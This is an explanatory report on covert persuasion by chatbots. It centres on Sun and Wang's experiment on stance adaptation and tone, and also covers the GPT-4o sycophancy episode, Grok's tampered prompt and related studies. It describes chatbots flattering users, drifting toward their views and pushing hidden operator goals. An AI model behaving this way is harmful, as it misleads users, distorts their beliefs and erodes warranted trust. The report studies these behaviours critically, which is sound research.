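# Covert persuasion by chatbots that appear neutral and authentic

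## What covert persuasion by a chatbot means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. People use them to look up facts, get advice and think through political and moral questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, put the weekly users of ChatGPT alone at 700 million, up from 200 million a year before. A source that so many people consult can shape what they believe, sometimes without their knowing it.

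Covert persuasion is influencing someone's views without disclosing the aim, the slant or the tailoring to that person. The term covers both a chatbot whose operator has told it to promote a policy and one that has learned through training to agree with whoever is using it. Such influence can increase a user's trust in the chatbot or change the user's opinions, and either can happen without the other. The user may or may not notice. An experiment that settles whether trust, opinion or awareness changed therefore does not settle the other two.

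### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

In the widest sense, persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use the word this way and treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. They describe rational persuasion as being open about its goals and offering facts and reasons, so it succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is narrower still and means deliberately causing a false belief.

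*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines "persuasion" more narrowly, as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it affects how to read results. When Akbulut and colleagues report "persuasive efficacy", they count every change of mind, whether a sound argument or a trick produced it.

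A person can manipulate someone with true statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that the patient would be less likely to agree on hearing of a 10% fatality rate. Both figures are accurate, and philosophers dispute whether choosing the first one is manipulative. Manipulation can also be open. Most people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, although they are hard to miss. These examples conflict with an influential definition by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, which equates manipulation with hidden influence. Nagging also conflicts with other philosophers' view that the influencer's intention must be hidden, since a teenager who nags for a phone makes the intention clear.

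Undisclosed advocacy is harder to classify when the arguments are good. Suppose a company tells its chatbot to favor a policy, and the chatbot offers only accurate facts and valid reasons for it. This fails the DeepMind team's test for rational persuasion because the goal is not transparent, but it's unclear whether it bypasses the user's reasoning. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies forms of manipulation by chatbots, would probably classify it as manipulation because the chatbot pursues an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

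Most of these definitions also assume a manipulator with intentions. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that generative AI can mislead people when no identifiable human intention explains the influence. A chatbot that drifts toward each user's opinion fits that description. Asking what the user was told, instead of what anybody intended, makes it possible to study such cases without first settling whether software can manipulate. (European law adds a further condition, significant harm, to its own ban on manipulative AI.)

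### What a chatbot can hide

The most obvious thing to conceal is that the chatbot has an aim. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot for a field experiment and gave some versions "private confidential goals". They instructed these versions to add a sentence or two for or against universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone, whenever a conversation about jobs or money offered an opening, and then move on. A user who asked about automation would see a helpful answer with a passing policy remark in it, and no sign that the remark was meant to persuade.

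A chatbot's answers can be slanted even if nobody at the company intended it. For example, if its information about a border dispute comes largely from one government's news outlets, its answers may favor that government. An answer can also be slanted when every sentence in it is true, because of which arguments it puts first, which sources it mentions, and which objections it omits.

Tailoring is the hardest of the three for a user to detect, because each user sees only one set of answers. A chatbot could support two people's opposite views on driverless cars, and neither person would have reason to be suspicious unless they compared answers. Disclosing one of the three also doesn't reveal the others. Users who see an advertising label learn that someone has paid to influence them, but not that the pitch draws on their past conversations.

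### Toward the user, or toward a position of its own

A chatbot's stance is the position its answers favor on a question. Influence can run in two directions, and each requires different evidence.

In one form of covert persuasion, the chatbot shifts toward the user's view. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a chatbot opens with a balanced view of autonomous vehicles, and the user replies that driverless cars are risky. The chatbot then praises the user's thoughtfulness and dwells on the dangers, mentioning possible safety benefits only to set them aside. The paper distinguishes stance adaptation, in which *what* the chatbot says moves toward the user's stated view, from demeanor, which is *how* the chatbot says it and may be complimentary or neutral. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts warrant, can involve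 either, so a chatbot can be sycophantic by adopting a user's opinion even in a neutral tone.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much both people and chatbots changed their positions in such conversations. The study had 266 participants and covered 50 controversial topics. Some participants read a fixed statement, while others debated a standard chatbot or one that had personal information about them. The participants' opinions barely changed. The chatbots' stances shifted considerably more, toward those of the participants, and access to personal information increased the shift on both sides. The worry is that users who test an opinion against a seemingly independent source will get back something close to their own view, and may take it as confirmation.

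A chatbot can instead draw the user toward a position of its own, which is a hidden slant if nobody tells the user about that position. The universal basic income experiment is an example, because the chatbot argued against whatever view a participant already held. Someone usually stands to gain from a hidden slant, whereas a chatbot can reinforce its users' views without serving anyone's agenda. Asking a chatbot the same neutral question many times may reveal a fixed slant, but it will miss stance adaptation, which begins only after the user has expressed a view.

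### Where a stance comes from

Models learn from huge collections of web pages and can pick up the slant of those pages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from collections that developers use for training. Among state media pages in English, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The late jump came mainly from independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. State media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, compared with 17.8% of Uyghur pages. These figures don't prove that state media influences models' answers, but Li and colleagues cite stronger evidence from an experiment by Waight and colleagues, in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favorable toward the Chinese government.

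Developers then adjust the model with ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them on signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how this can go wrong (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). If people tend to prefer answers that accept their premises, the scoring system learns to reward agreement, and training on those scores makes the model more likely to agree.

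The preference for agreeable answers is weaker than the standard story suggests, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). In three large sets of human ratings, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. The study also looked at automated judges, which developers use in place of human raters. In a test on one small model, scoring rules that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that played those values down.

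The simplest way to make a chatbot persuade covertly is through its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives it and that users normally do not see. The operator can edit this text without retraining the model, and the change applies to every conversation at once.

Many chatbots also search for documents before they answer. When Li and colleagues supplied a model with a country's state media and asked it about territorial disputes, its answers moved toward that country's claims. English-language outlets aimed at foreign readers had the strongest effect.

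Finally, stored information about the user can make a chatbot too agreeable. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Personal conversation from a different user also raised it, so the effect doesn't come only from the model having information about this user's views. Generally, memory and ratings push a chatbot toward agreeing with its users, while training data, system prompts and retrieved documents can give it a slant unrelated to the user's views.

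### GPT-4o and Grok

The best-known case of a chatbot shifting toward its users' views followed an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. By that Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt late that night as a stopgap and on Monday began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account that followed, OpenAI described more worrying behavior, writing that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

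OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company released it on that basis, although some expert testers said it felt slightly off. This is evidence about whether people trust a chatbot and notice its faults, since users approved of a model that OpenAI withdrew within days of release. It doesn't show that the model changed anyone's opinions, because OpenAI did not report measuring them.

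On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reported that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said the change had circumvented its review process. IT-Online reported that xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

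This episode is a poor example of stealth. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that the claims appeared in public, in reply to questions about baseball, and stopped within hours. An instruction that applied only when users asked about South Africa would have been much harder to spot. The episode still shows how easily someone can give a widely used chatbot a political message.

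### How researchers measure a change of mind

In most studies, people rate how far they agree with a statement, talk with a chatbot, and then rate their agreement again. Akbulut and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 100, with at least five exchanges between the two ratings. Ratings can also change because people think about the topic for longer or guess what the researchers hope to find, so a control group answers the same questions without the persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the groups.

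The meaning of that difference depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that already favored one side, so their result measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading. Velez and colleagues compared an openly persuasive conversation with a chat about autumn, which measures the effect of everything in the persuasive conversation, including plain information. The same chatbot could score quite differently in the two designs.

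Researchers also measure attitudes on different scales, which makes their results hard to compare. Simon describes a British study with more than 42,000 participants in which conversations moved attitudes by about 10 points on a 0–100 scale, but other studies use scales with five or seven steps. To adjust for this, researchers often divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely opinions in the sample spread around the average. Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which they report as 0.36 SD. One SD in that sample is therefore 0.49 ÷ 0.36, or about 1.36 points, so an effect of 0.10 SD would be about 0.14 points. The average would change by that much if one person in seven moved up one step and everyone else did not change.

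The effect of the same conversation looks even larger when measured as a vote. When Velez and colleagues recoded one of their questions as a yes-or-no ballot, counting neutral answers as a no, the shift was 21 percentage points. A modest average shift can change many people's votes if they start close to the cutoff. Effects in percentage points and scale points are therefore not directly comparable, even when both come from the same people.

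Agreement ratings also measure reinforcement imprecisely, because someone who already agrees completely can't give a higher rating when their conviction grows. Jiang and colleagues therefore asked participants how confident they were as well as how much they agreed. Akbulut and colleagues added decisions with consequences, including one that involved money, because a person may give a different answer without being ready to act on it. In everyday use, many people never receive the persuasive message, which lowers the average effect.

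Studies need to ask about trust and awareness separately from policy views, because a person can think a chatbot is biased and trying to persuade them and still change their view. Velez and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot felt biased and whether it seemed to be trying to persuade them, and asked about policy separately.

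## An experiment on agreement, tone and perceived authenticity

Sun and Wang measured trust, opinions and, less directly, awareness in one experiment, in which 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. They presented it in April 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They tested whether people trust a chatbot more or less when it moves toward their opinion, and whether its tone matters. Their main finding was that a chatbot that adapted its stance seemed more authentic than one that kept to a balanced view if its tone was neutral, but less authentic if its tone was complimentary. Authentic here means that users felt its responses were sincere and not put on to please them. If that's right, users are most likely to mistake sycophancy for sincerity when the chatbot doesn't flatter them.

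### Four versions of one chatbot

Sun and Wang built the chatbot on GPT-4o and wrote four system prompts, one for each combination of stance (adaptive or consistent) and demeanor (complimentary or neutral). All four versions drew on the same background articles about self-driving cars, and each participant talked with one version, chosen at random.

The adaptive versions were instructed to open with a balanced view and then follow the user's opinions. They were to provide information that strengthened those opinions, even biased or uninformed ones, and to avoid counterarguments. The consistent versions were instructed to acknowledge the user's opinion but always present pros and cons.

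For the complimentary tone, Sun and Wang asked for warm language, enthusiasm, follow-up questions and phrases such as "I'm so glad you brought that up". For the neutral tone, they asked for a machine-like manner and detached, precise and authoritative language, with no "please", "thank you", apologies or hedging.

In the paper's sample conversations, the complimentary adaptive version told a skeptic that they were "absolutely spot-on" about cybersecurity and called a later remark brilliant. The neutral adaptive version didn't praise an enthusiast, but said the available data supported their observation and listed safety results. Both versions took the user's side, but the neutral answers read like a summary of the evidence. The complimentary consistent version, which did not adapt to the user, called a worry about hacking thoughtful, then described how manufacturers protect their cars.

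Sun and Wang needed a topic with both supporters and opponents, so that the chatbot would adapt in both directions. In a preliminary survey of 101 people, 45% viewed autonomous vehicles positively and 40% negatively, while opinion on climate change, social media and AI in healthcare was much more lopsided. For the main experiment, they recruited 250 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They removed 19 who didn't enter the code the chatbot gave out at the end and 7 who failed attention checks. The average completion time was 5.8 minutes, so the conversations were short.

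### How they measured authenticity, awareness and trust

After the chat, participants rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

- "The chatbot's responses felt artificial to me."
- "The chatbot's messages seemed insincere."
- "The chatbot is pretending something just to please its users."

Sun and Wang reversed the scores, so a higher number means more perceived authenticity. The statements don't all measure the same thing. A stiff chatbot can feel artificial without seeming insincere, and agreeing with the statement about pleasing users is close to calling the chatbot a sycophant.

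Three other statements concerned whether the chatbot seemed to change its stand, adjust its opinions or become more aligned with the participant during the conversation. Sun and Wang included them to check that the adaptive instructions had worked, but the responses are also the study's best evidence on whether people notice the chatbot adapting.

The experiment measured trust in three ways. Cognitive trust is confidence in the chatbot's competence and reliability. Affective trust is more emotional, and one of its items is about whether losing access to the chatbot would feel like a personal loss. Behavioral intention is a person's willingness to keep using the chatbot and recommend it.

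### Authenticity depended on the combination

Sun and Wang predicted that adaptation would make the chatbot seem less authentic. With both tones combined, adaptation made no detectable difference (p = .81). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05.

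The overall result hid opposite differences under the two tones:

| Perceived authenticity (1–7) | Adaptive stance | Consistent stance | Adaptive minus consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral demeanor | 4.09 | 3.71 | +0.38 |
| Complimentary demeanor | 3.55 | 4.03 | −0.48 |

The interaction between adaptation and tone was statistically significant (F = 4.58, p = .033), which suggests that the effect of adaptation on authenticity ratings depended on tone. The interaction was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings that the other factors did not explain.

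Adaptation had a clearer effect on psychological reactance, the irritation and counterarguing that arise when people feel pushed. Reactance averaged 2.09 with the adaptive versions and 2.75 with the consistent ones (p = .004). This makes sense because the consistent versions kept objecting to whatever the participant believed. The complimentary tone increased social presence, the feeling of dealing with a person, from 3.56 to 4.10 (p = .01).

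Participants were not very good at telling whether the chatbot had adapted. On the statements about shifting opinions, the adaptive versions averaged 4.58 and the consistent versions 4.01. The difference is significant, but people whose chatbot was instructed never to change its position still rated it in the middle of the scale. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores, assuming bell-shaped ratings, suggests that someone who had talked with an adaptive version would give a higher rating than someone who had talked with a consistent version about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

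This comparison combines the two tones, so it can't show whether adaptation is harder to notice without compliments. *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), an account of the research from Sun's university, the University of Florida, states that the shifting opinions became much less noticeable without the compliments. The authenticity ratings don't establish that, because a person can notice that a chatbot has come around to their view and still consider it sincere.

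### Good arguments and "yes men"

One participant, a 26-year-old man, noticed that the chatbot was agreeing with him but didn't think it was programmed to. He thought it agreed because "I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". Another man, aged 22, thought it was fine for an AI to adjust as long as the user had credible arguments. That is a reasonable standard for a human listener, but the adaptive versions of the chatbot had instructions to support the user whether or not the arguments were any good, and nothing in the conversation would have revealed this.

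Several participants who got both adaptation and compliments were suspicious. A 24-year-old man called the chatbot "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a yes man whom people stop taking seriously. A 34-year-old woman complained that it agreed with everything she said without adding much information.

Other participants liked being contradicted politely. A 69-year-old man found the chatbot warm and personable and enjoyed the way its points "pleasantly countered my statements". A 38-year-old woman said it had built on her opinions and given her ideas she hadn't thought of. Selected quotations can't show how common each reaction was, but they do fit the ratings, and the remark about good points suggests why unflattering agreement might pass as sincere: people can credit it to themselves. (Theories of why people trust agreement are the subject of the next section.)

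### What happened to trust

The abstract of an earlier version of the study, which called the tone factor "friendliness", states that adding sycophancy to a friendly chatbot lowers user trust. The evidence for this is indirect because Sun and Wang don't report average trust for each of the four chatbots. They report mediation analyses, which estimate how much of an effect on trust occurs through another variable, such as reactance.

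Adaptation was associated, through reduced reactance, with 0.25 points more cognitive trust (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.42) and 0.15 points more behavioral intention. It showed no effect on affective trust through this path (−0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.04), although Sun and Wang count their prediction about trust as supported. The complimentary tone was associated, through social presence, with 0.16 points more cognitive trust, 0.27 points more affective trust and 0.17 points more behavioral intention.

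Lower perceived authenticity worked in the opposite direction, reducing cognitive trust, when compliments and adaptation were combined. Sun and Wang estimate that adaptation changed the effect of a complimentary tone on cognitive trust through authenticity by −0.16. Dividing this by the corresponding difference in authenticity (−0.86) implies that each extra point of authenticity was associated with about 0.19 more points of cognitive trust. The complimentary adaptive version scored 0.54 points lower on authenticity than the neutral adaptive one, which would lower cognitive trust by about 0.10 points.

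That loss is smaller than the 0.16 points that the complimentary tone gained through social presence. The estimates come from separate analyses, so we can't simply add them up, but they give no reason to think that flattering users reduced trust in the adaptive chatbot overall. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that flattery combined with adaptation lowered one ingredient of trust.

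The experiment also has a common weakness of mediation studies, because participants rated reactance, social presence, authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire after the conversation. Someone who had already decided that the chatbot was reliable may have reported less irritation for that reason. Random assignment shows that the prompts caused the difference in reactance, but not that reactance then caused the difference in trust.

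### Checking the crossing pattern

Sun and Wang don't publish separate tests of the difference within each tone, but readers can approximate them from the means and standard errors. (A standard error is the typical amount by which a sample average misses the true one.) The following figures are approximations calculated this way, not results from the paper.

With the neutral tone, the adaptive version's mean had a standard error of 0.21 and the consistent version's had one of 0.20, so the difference between them has a standard error of 0.29. That difference was 0.38, or about 1.3 standard errors. With the complimentary tone, the difference was 0.48, or about 1.7 standard errors. A difference usually has to be at least about 2 standard errors to count as significant, so neither appears to qualify. The earlier version of the paper called the complimentary-tone difference significant but gave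 no test for it.

The interaction can still be significant because it combines the two differences, which point in opposite directions. Together they come to 0.86 points, or 2.1 standard errors. Squaring that ratio gives an F of about 4.5, close to the published 4.58, so the calculation seems roughly right.

The experiment therefore provides some evidence that tone changes how adaptation affects perceived authenticity. It provides much weaker evidence for either half of the pattern, including the half that matters most for covert persuasion, that a neutral chatbot seems more authentic when it adapts than when it doesn't. The evidence for a difference between the two adaptive versions is slightly stronger. The neutral one scored 0.54 points higher than the complimentary one, about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

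Sun and Wang had also planned for a larger effect, calculating that 128 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized interaction. The interaction they found was a little over half that size, and detecting one so small with the same reliability would take roughly 385 people. The result could still be correct, but it needs to be replicated because the effect is small, the p-value is .033, and they had treated the interaction between stance and tone as an open question, without predicting its direction.

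The overall average for authenticity is 4.25, which is higher than the average for any of the four versions. An overall average should lie between the group averages, and Sun and Wang don't explain the discrepancy. They adjusted the group figures for participants' familiarity with ChatGPT, attitudes toward AI and interest in the topic, but that is unlikely to account for a gap this large.

One possible explanation is that the overall average comes from the scores before reversal. Reversing 4.25 on a seven-point scale gives 3.75, which fits the group averages. The figures would fit equally well if the group averages were the ones left unreversed, and the main finding would then be the opposite of the one reported. The mediation results make this unlikely, because they imply that people with higher scores trusted the chatbot more, as one would expect if high scores meant authenticity rather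 than artificiality. The raw data would show which averages were reversed.

The check on tone has a similar problem. The paper gives average friendliness ratings of 4.97 and 4.81 for the two tones, each with a standard error of 0.11. Those figures would produce an F of about 1, not the reported 6.39. The earlier version of the paper gives 4.81 for both tones. The most likely cause is a misprint, especially since a pilot with 98 other people found a clear difference (5.22 against 4.52). Finally, the intervals for the effects of authenticity on affective trust and behavioral intention are about half as wide as their standard errors would normally imply. At the usual width, both intervals would include zero.

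### Opinions about self-driving cars

Participants rated self-driving cars before and after the conversation on four scales, such as harmful to beneficial and foolish to wise. Neither stance (p = .507), tone (p = .721) nor the combination of the two (p = .248) significantly affected how much their attitudes changed. Most people's ratings stayed the same or moved by one point, and those who began at either extreme were the most stable.

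This is weaker evidence against reinforcement than it looks. An adaptive chatbot would likely make supporters more favorable and opponents less so, and in a sample with similar numbers of each, those changes would largely cancel out in the average.

Sun and Wang also looked at whether the conversations reinforced participants' initial views. With the neutral tone, they counted 72.9% of participants as reinforced after talking with the adaptive version and 57.1% after talking with the consistent version. This resembles the effect that critics of sycophancy worry about, but it should be treated as exploratory. The average change was larger for the consistent version (0.45) than for the adaptive one (0.40). The paper's text also gives 67.9% where its table has 72.9%.

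Assuming about 56 people in each group, the gap between 72.9% and 57.1% is around 1.8 standard errors, and the gap between 67.9% and 57.1% is around 1.2. Neither would be significant. The paper's discussion still attributes meaningful changes of attitude to the consistent versions, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of any significant effect.

The experiment can't rule out reinforcement over a longer period, because its conversations lasted only a few minutes and people can use the same chatbot for months.

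### Limits of the design

Sun and Wang acknowledge that they used a single topic, which is less tied to political identity than many others. People may be more suspicious of a chatbot that comes around to their view on abortion or immigration, or more grateful for its support. Each participant had only one brief conversation, so the study can't show whether a neutral adaptive chatbot would still seem authentic after agreeing with someone many times. The participants, recruited through Prolific, may also know more about technology than most people. Models differ in how sycophantic they are by default, so the same instructions might have produced more or less adaptation in a model other than GPT-4o.

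The two tones also differed in more than compliments, which makes the results harder to interpret. The neutral versions were more formal and authoritative, and had instructions not to hedge. Their agreement may have seemed sincere because it came without praise, or because it sounded like an expert's verdict. The complimentary versions combined praise with enthusiasm and follow-up questions. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, treats obsequiousness and excitement as separate facets of sycophancy, and an experiment could vary them separately. A version that was warm and chatty but never praised the user would help show which feature people found insincere.

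### No replication with people so far

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human participants. The closest attempt is *When AI Flatters Too Much* (Hu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology that reused Sun and Wang's prompts and topic. Its 128 participants were simulated by a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which played young adults with assigned traits and also played the chatbot. Hu found no significant effect on trust or opinions, though the simulated users rated the flattering, adaptive version slightly more trustworthy (6.02 against 5.80).

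Even with real people, this design couldn't have tested the crossing pattern. Hu compared only the complimentary adaptive version with the neutral consistent one, so stance and tone always changed together. The simulated users also didn't perceive significantly more agreement from the adaptive chatbot, only more validation.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides a better independent test. In one of its experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response to it. The response either took their side or told them they were in the wrong, in either a warm or a machine-like style. Participants then rated the AI on moral trust, a six-item scale that includes whether it "is genuine".

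Agreement increased moral trust less when the AI's style was warm than when it was machine-like (interaction −0.63, 95% confidence interval −1.16 to −0.10). Assuming the analysis was coded in the usual way, agreement added about 0.61 points in the machine-like style and essentially nothing in the warm one. Agreement also increased willingness to use the AI again, by about 0.83 points in the machine-like style and 0.26 in the warm one.

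This supports the part of Sun and Wang's finding that people judge agreement more favorably when the tone is plain. It doesn't reproduce the penalty for combining agreement with warmth, because warm agreement did about as well on moral trust as warm disagreement. The experiments also differ in important ways. Cheng and colleagues' participants read a single verdict on somebody's behavior, so they never saw the AI change its position. The warm style imitated a close friend and didn't necessarily include more praise. Moral trust also covers integrity and goodwill as well as genuineness.

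Tone affected what participants thought of the AI. But it made no significant difference to how strongly they felt they were in the right in the dispute or how willing they were to make amends, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in the journal version of the same study. If the same is true of political opinions, a developer could remove every compliment from a sycophantic chatbot without making it less influential.

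Two other experiments bear on parts of the pattern. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with differently instructed versions of one model. Participants trusted the default version more than one that put accuracy before agreement, but they rated a heavily sycophantic version about the same as the default. This is some evidence that people don't penalize obvious sycophancy, although Naveed and Fain didn't vary tone separately from agreement. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), trust averaged 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced participants' views and 4.56 for one that opposed them. A chatbot can evidently stay balanced without losing people's trust, at least if they don't see balance as opposition.

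### Sun and Wang's design recommendations

Sun and Wang's main recommendation is that chatbots should tell users when they are adapting to them. This follows naturally from the remark about good points, since that participant saw the agreement and misjudged its cause. The recommendation is harder to carry out than it sounds. An adaptive system prompt is easy to disclose, but a model that learned in training to agree with people has no obvious moment at which to announce it. The experiment didn't include a version with a notice, so it can't say whether one would help. (Tests of warnings come later, with other protections.)

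The researchers also advise developers to make friendly chatbots keep to consistent positions and present conflicting perspectives, even when users disagree. The complimentary consistent version scored 4.03 for authenticity, practically the same as the neutral adaptive version's 4.09, so a chatbot doesn't need to agree with people to seem sincere. However, the higher reactance scores for the consistent versions suggest that a chatbot that disagrees may irritate people more.

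Other proposals rely more on users. A chatbot could occasionally ask people to think of counterarguments, and organizations could teach them to recognize how AI systems persuade. Sun and Wang also suggest letting users adjust how friendly a chatbot is and how much it adapts to their opinions. Such a setting would at least make the adaptation visible to users. But some people would presumably choose more agreement, and having their views reinforced can still leave them with a worse understanding of the subject, even if they asked for it.

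For developers, they point to other researchers' work on reducing sycophancy itself, such as training models further on specially written examples and combining several people's judgments when rating a model's answers. These methods have the advantage that users don't need to notice anything.

A developer who follows the advice to put authenticity before agreement, and takes high authenticity ratings as the goal, could end up with the neutral adaptive chatbot, which had the highest average rating of the four. Sun told the university, "People can often recognize excessive flattery", but adaptation in a neutral tone may increase perceived authenticity. A better way for developers to find out whether a chatbot is adapting is to give it the same question from users with opposite views and compare the answers.

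## Why users take an agreeing chatbot for an unbiased one

The linguist Dan Jurafsky told Stanford University (2026) that "users are aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways." But in experiments by his team, people whose AI adviser took their side described it as objective, fair and free from bias. They may have known that chatbots tend to flatter without considering that the answer they were reading might be an example.

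Researchers have several explanations for why users take an agreeing chatbot for an unbiased one. Users may not notice a chatbot shifting toward their views, or may take agreement as a sign of fairness. They may argue back less than they would with a person, and become suspicious only when the flattery is obvious. They may also count each agreement as new evidence that they are right. All of these could be true at once, but the evidence is uneven. The evidence is fairly good that people rate a chatbot lower for disagreeing with them. The evidence that they overlook gradual shifts is weaker than the researchers reporting it suggest.

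### How much of the drift users notice

Jiang and colleagues compared the actual drift in their debates with the drift participants perceived. They instructed GPT-4o to start strongly opposed to each participant's view. After at least ten minutes of debate, participants rated how similar the two positions had been at the start and at the end.

On a five-point scale, the standard chatbot moved by an average of 1.19 points and the one with personal information by 1.48. Their participants moved by 0.87 and 0.93 points respectively, but people who only read a fixed statement moved by 0.75, so the conversations added very little. With the standard chatbot, the gap between person and chatbot roughly halved, from 3.46 to 1.71 points.

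Jiang and colleagues conclude that participants saw this narrowing as much smaller than it was. Their figures don't really support that, because the two measures use different scales. The actual gap could be at most four points, while perceived similarity could change by up to eight. Relative to the control group, the actual gap with the standard chatbot closed by 1.77 points, or 44% of the possible range, and perceived similarity rose by 2.32 points, or 29% of its range. Participants therefore noticed about two-thirds of the narrowing with the standard chatbot and about three-quarters with the personalized one.

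Even this may understate how much of the narrowing participants in the debates noticed. People in the control group reported that the AI had moved about one point closer to them, although they had only read a fixed statement. If that point isn't subtracted, participants in the debates perceived practically all of the narrowing.

Users can notice that a chatbot has moved toward their view without objecting to it. Participants rated the two versions 4.6 and 4.4 for sycophancy on a nine-point scale, slightly below the midpoint, and they didn't rate the personalized version as more sycophantic even though it moved further. Many may have thought that the chatbot had listened to them, which would have been partly correct, since its prompt allowed it to change its stance if the user raised compelling points. On average, it also moved from an extreme position toward the middle without crossing to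 the user's side, so it arguably became more balanced.

More worryingly, the chatbot's stance shifted about as often after messages that appealed to emotion (40%) or told a personal story (40%) as after those that used logical argument (41%). In a debate about apps selling location data, for example, the chatbot moved toward one participant's view after the participant said that the practice felt dystopian. If the quality of the arguments had determined the shifts, logical arguments should have worked better than emotional appeals. These percentages are rough, because the researchers used an automated classifier that often mislabeled participants' tactics. The measure of the chatbot's final position is also imperfect, because GPT-4o rated its own stance, and its rating exactly matched the majority judgment of two people and another model in only 66% of the cases the researchers checked.

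Better evidence suggests that people don't notice when a chatbot is agreeing with them if they can't judge the subject themselves. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs. Each student used one chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and another that corrected them. The students relied on unhelpful advice in about 47% of interactions with the first chatbot and 3% with the second. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the two, and on average they rated both equally helpful and reliable.

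This study was small, and its participants were novices who had little chance of spotting a wrong answer. It also looked at a chatbot endorsing technical claims rather than changing its position. Someone who has just debated a chatbot about community service can remember what it said ten minutes earlier. Users may therefore notice a change of position more easily than support that came too readily from the start.

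A chatbot's wording may also help disguise its agreement. According to Stanford University, the AI systems in Jurafsky's research rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to express support in neutral, academic-sounding language.

### Agreement as a sign of fairness

People tend to judge whether a source is biased by comparing it with what they already believe. This tendency comes from what psychologists call naive realism, the assumption that one's own view simply reflects the facts. Someone who assumes this will see a chatbot that agrees with them as reporting the facts and one that disagrees as having an agenda.

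*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. They also preferred the sycophantic chatbots, and brief conversations with them made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain.

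A sycophantic chatbot both presents facts that favor the user's side and validates the user, and the researchers then separated the two. The one-sided facts accounted for people becoming more extreme and more certain, while the validation accounted for their enjoyment. This is a problem for users who look out for flattery, because most of the persuasion comes from the one-sided facts.

The perception of bias is harder to interpret than the change in attitudes. People who enjoy a conversation may rate the other party higher on everything, including fairness. So some of the difference in perceived bias could reflect how much participants liked the chatbots rather than a belief that agreement is neutral.

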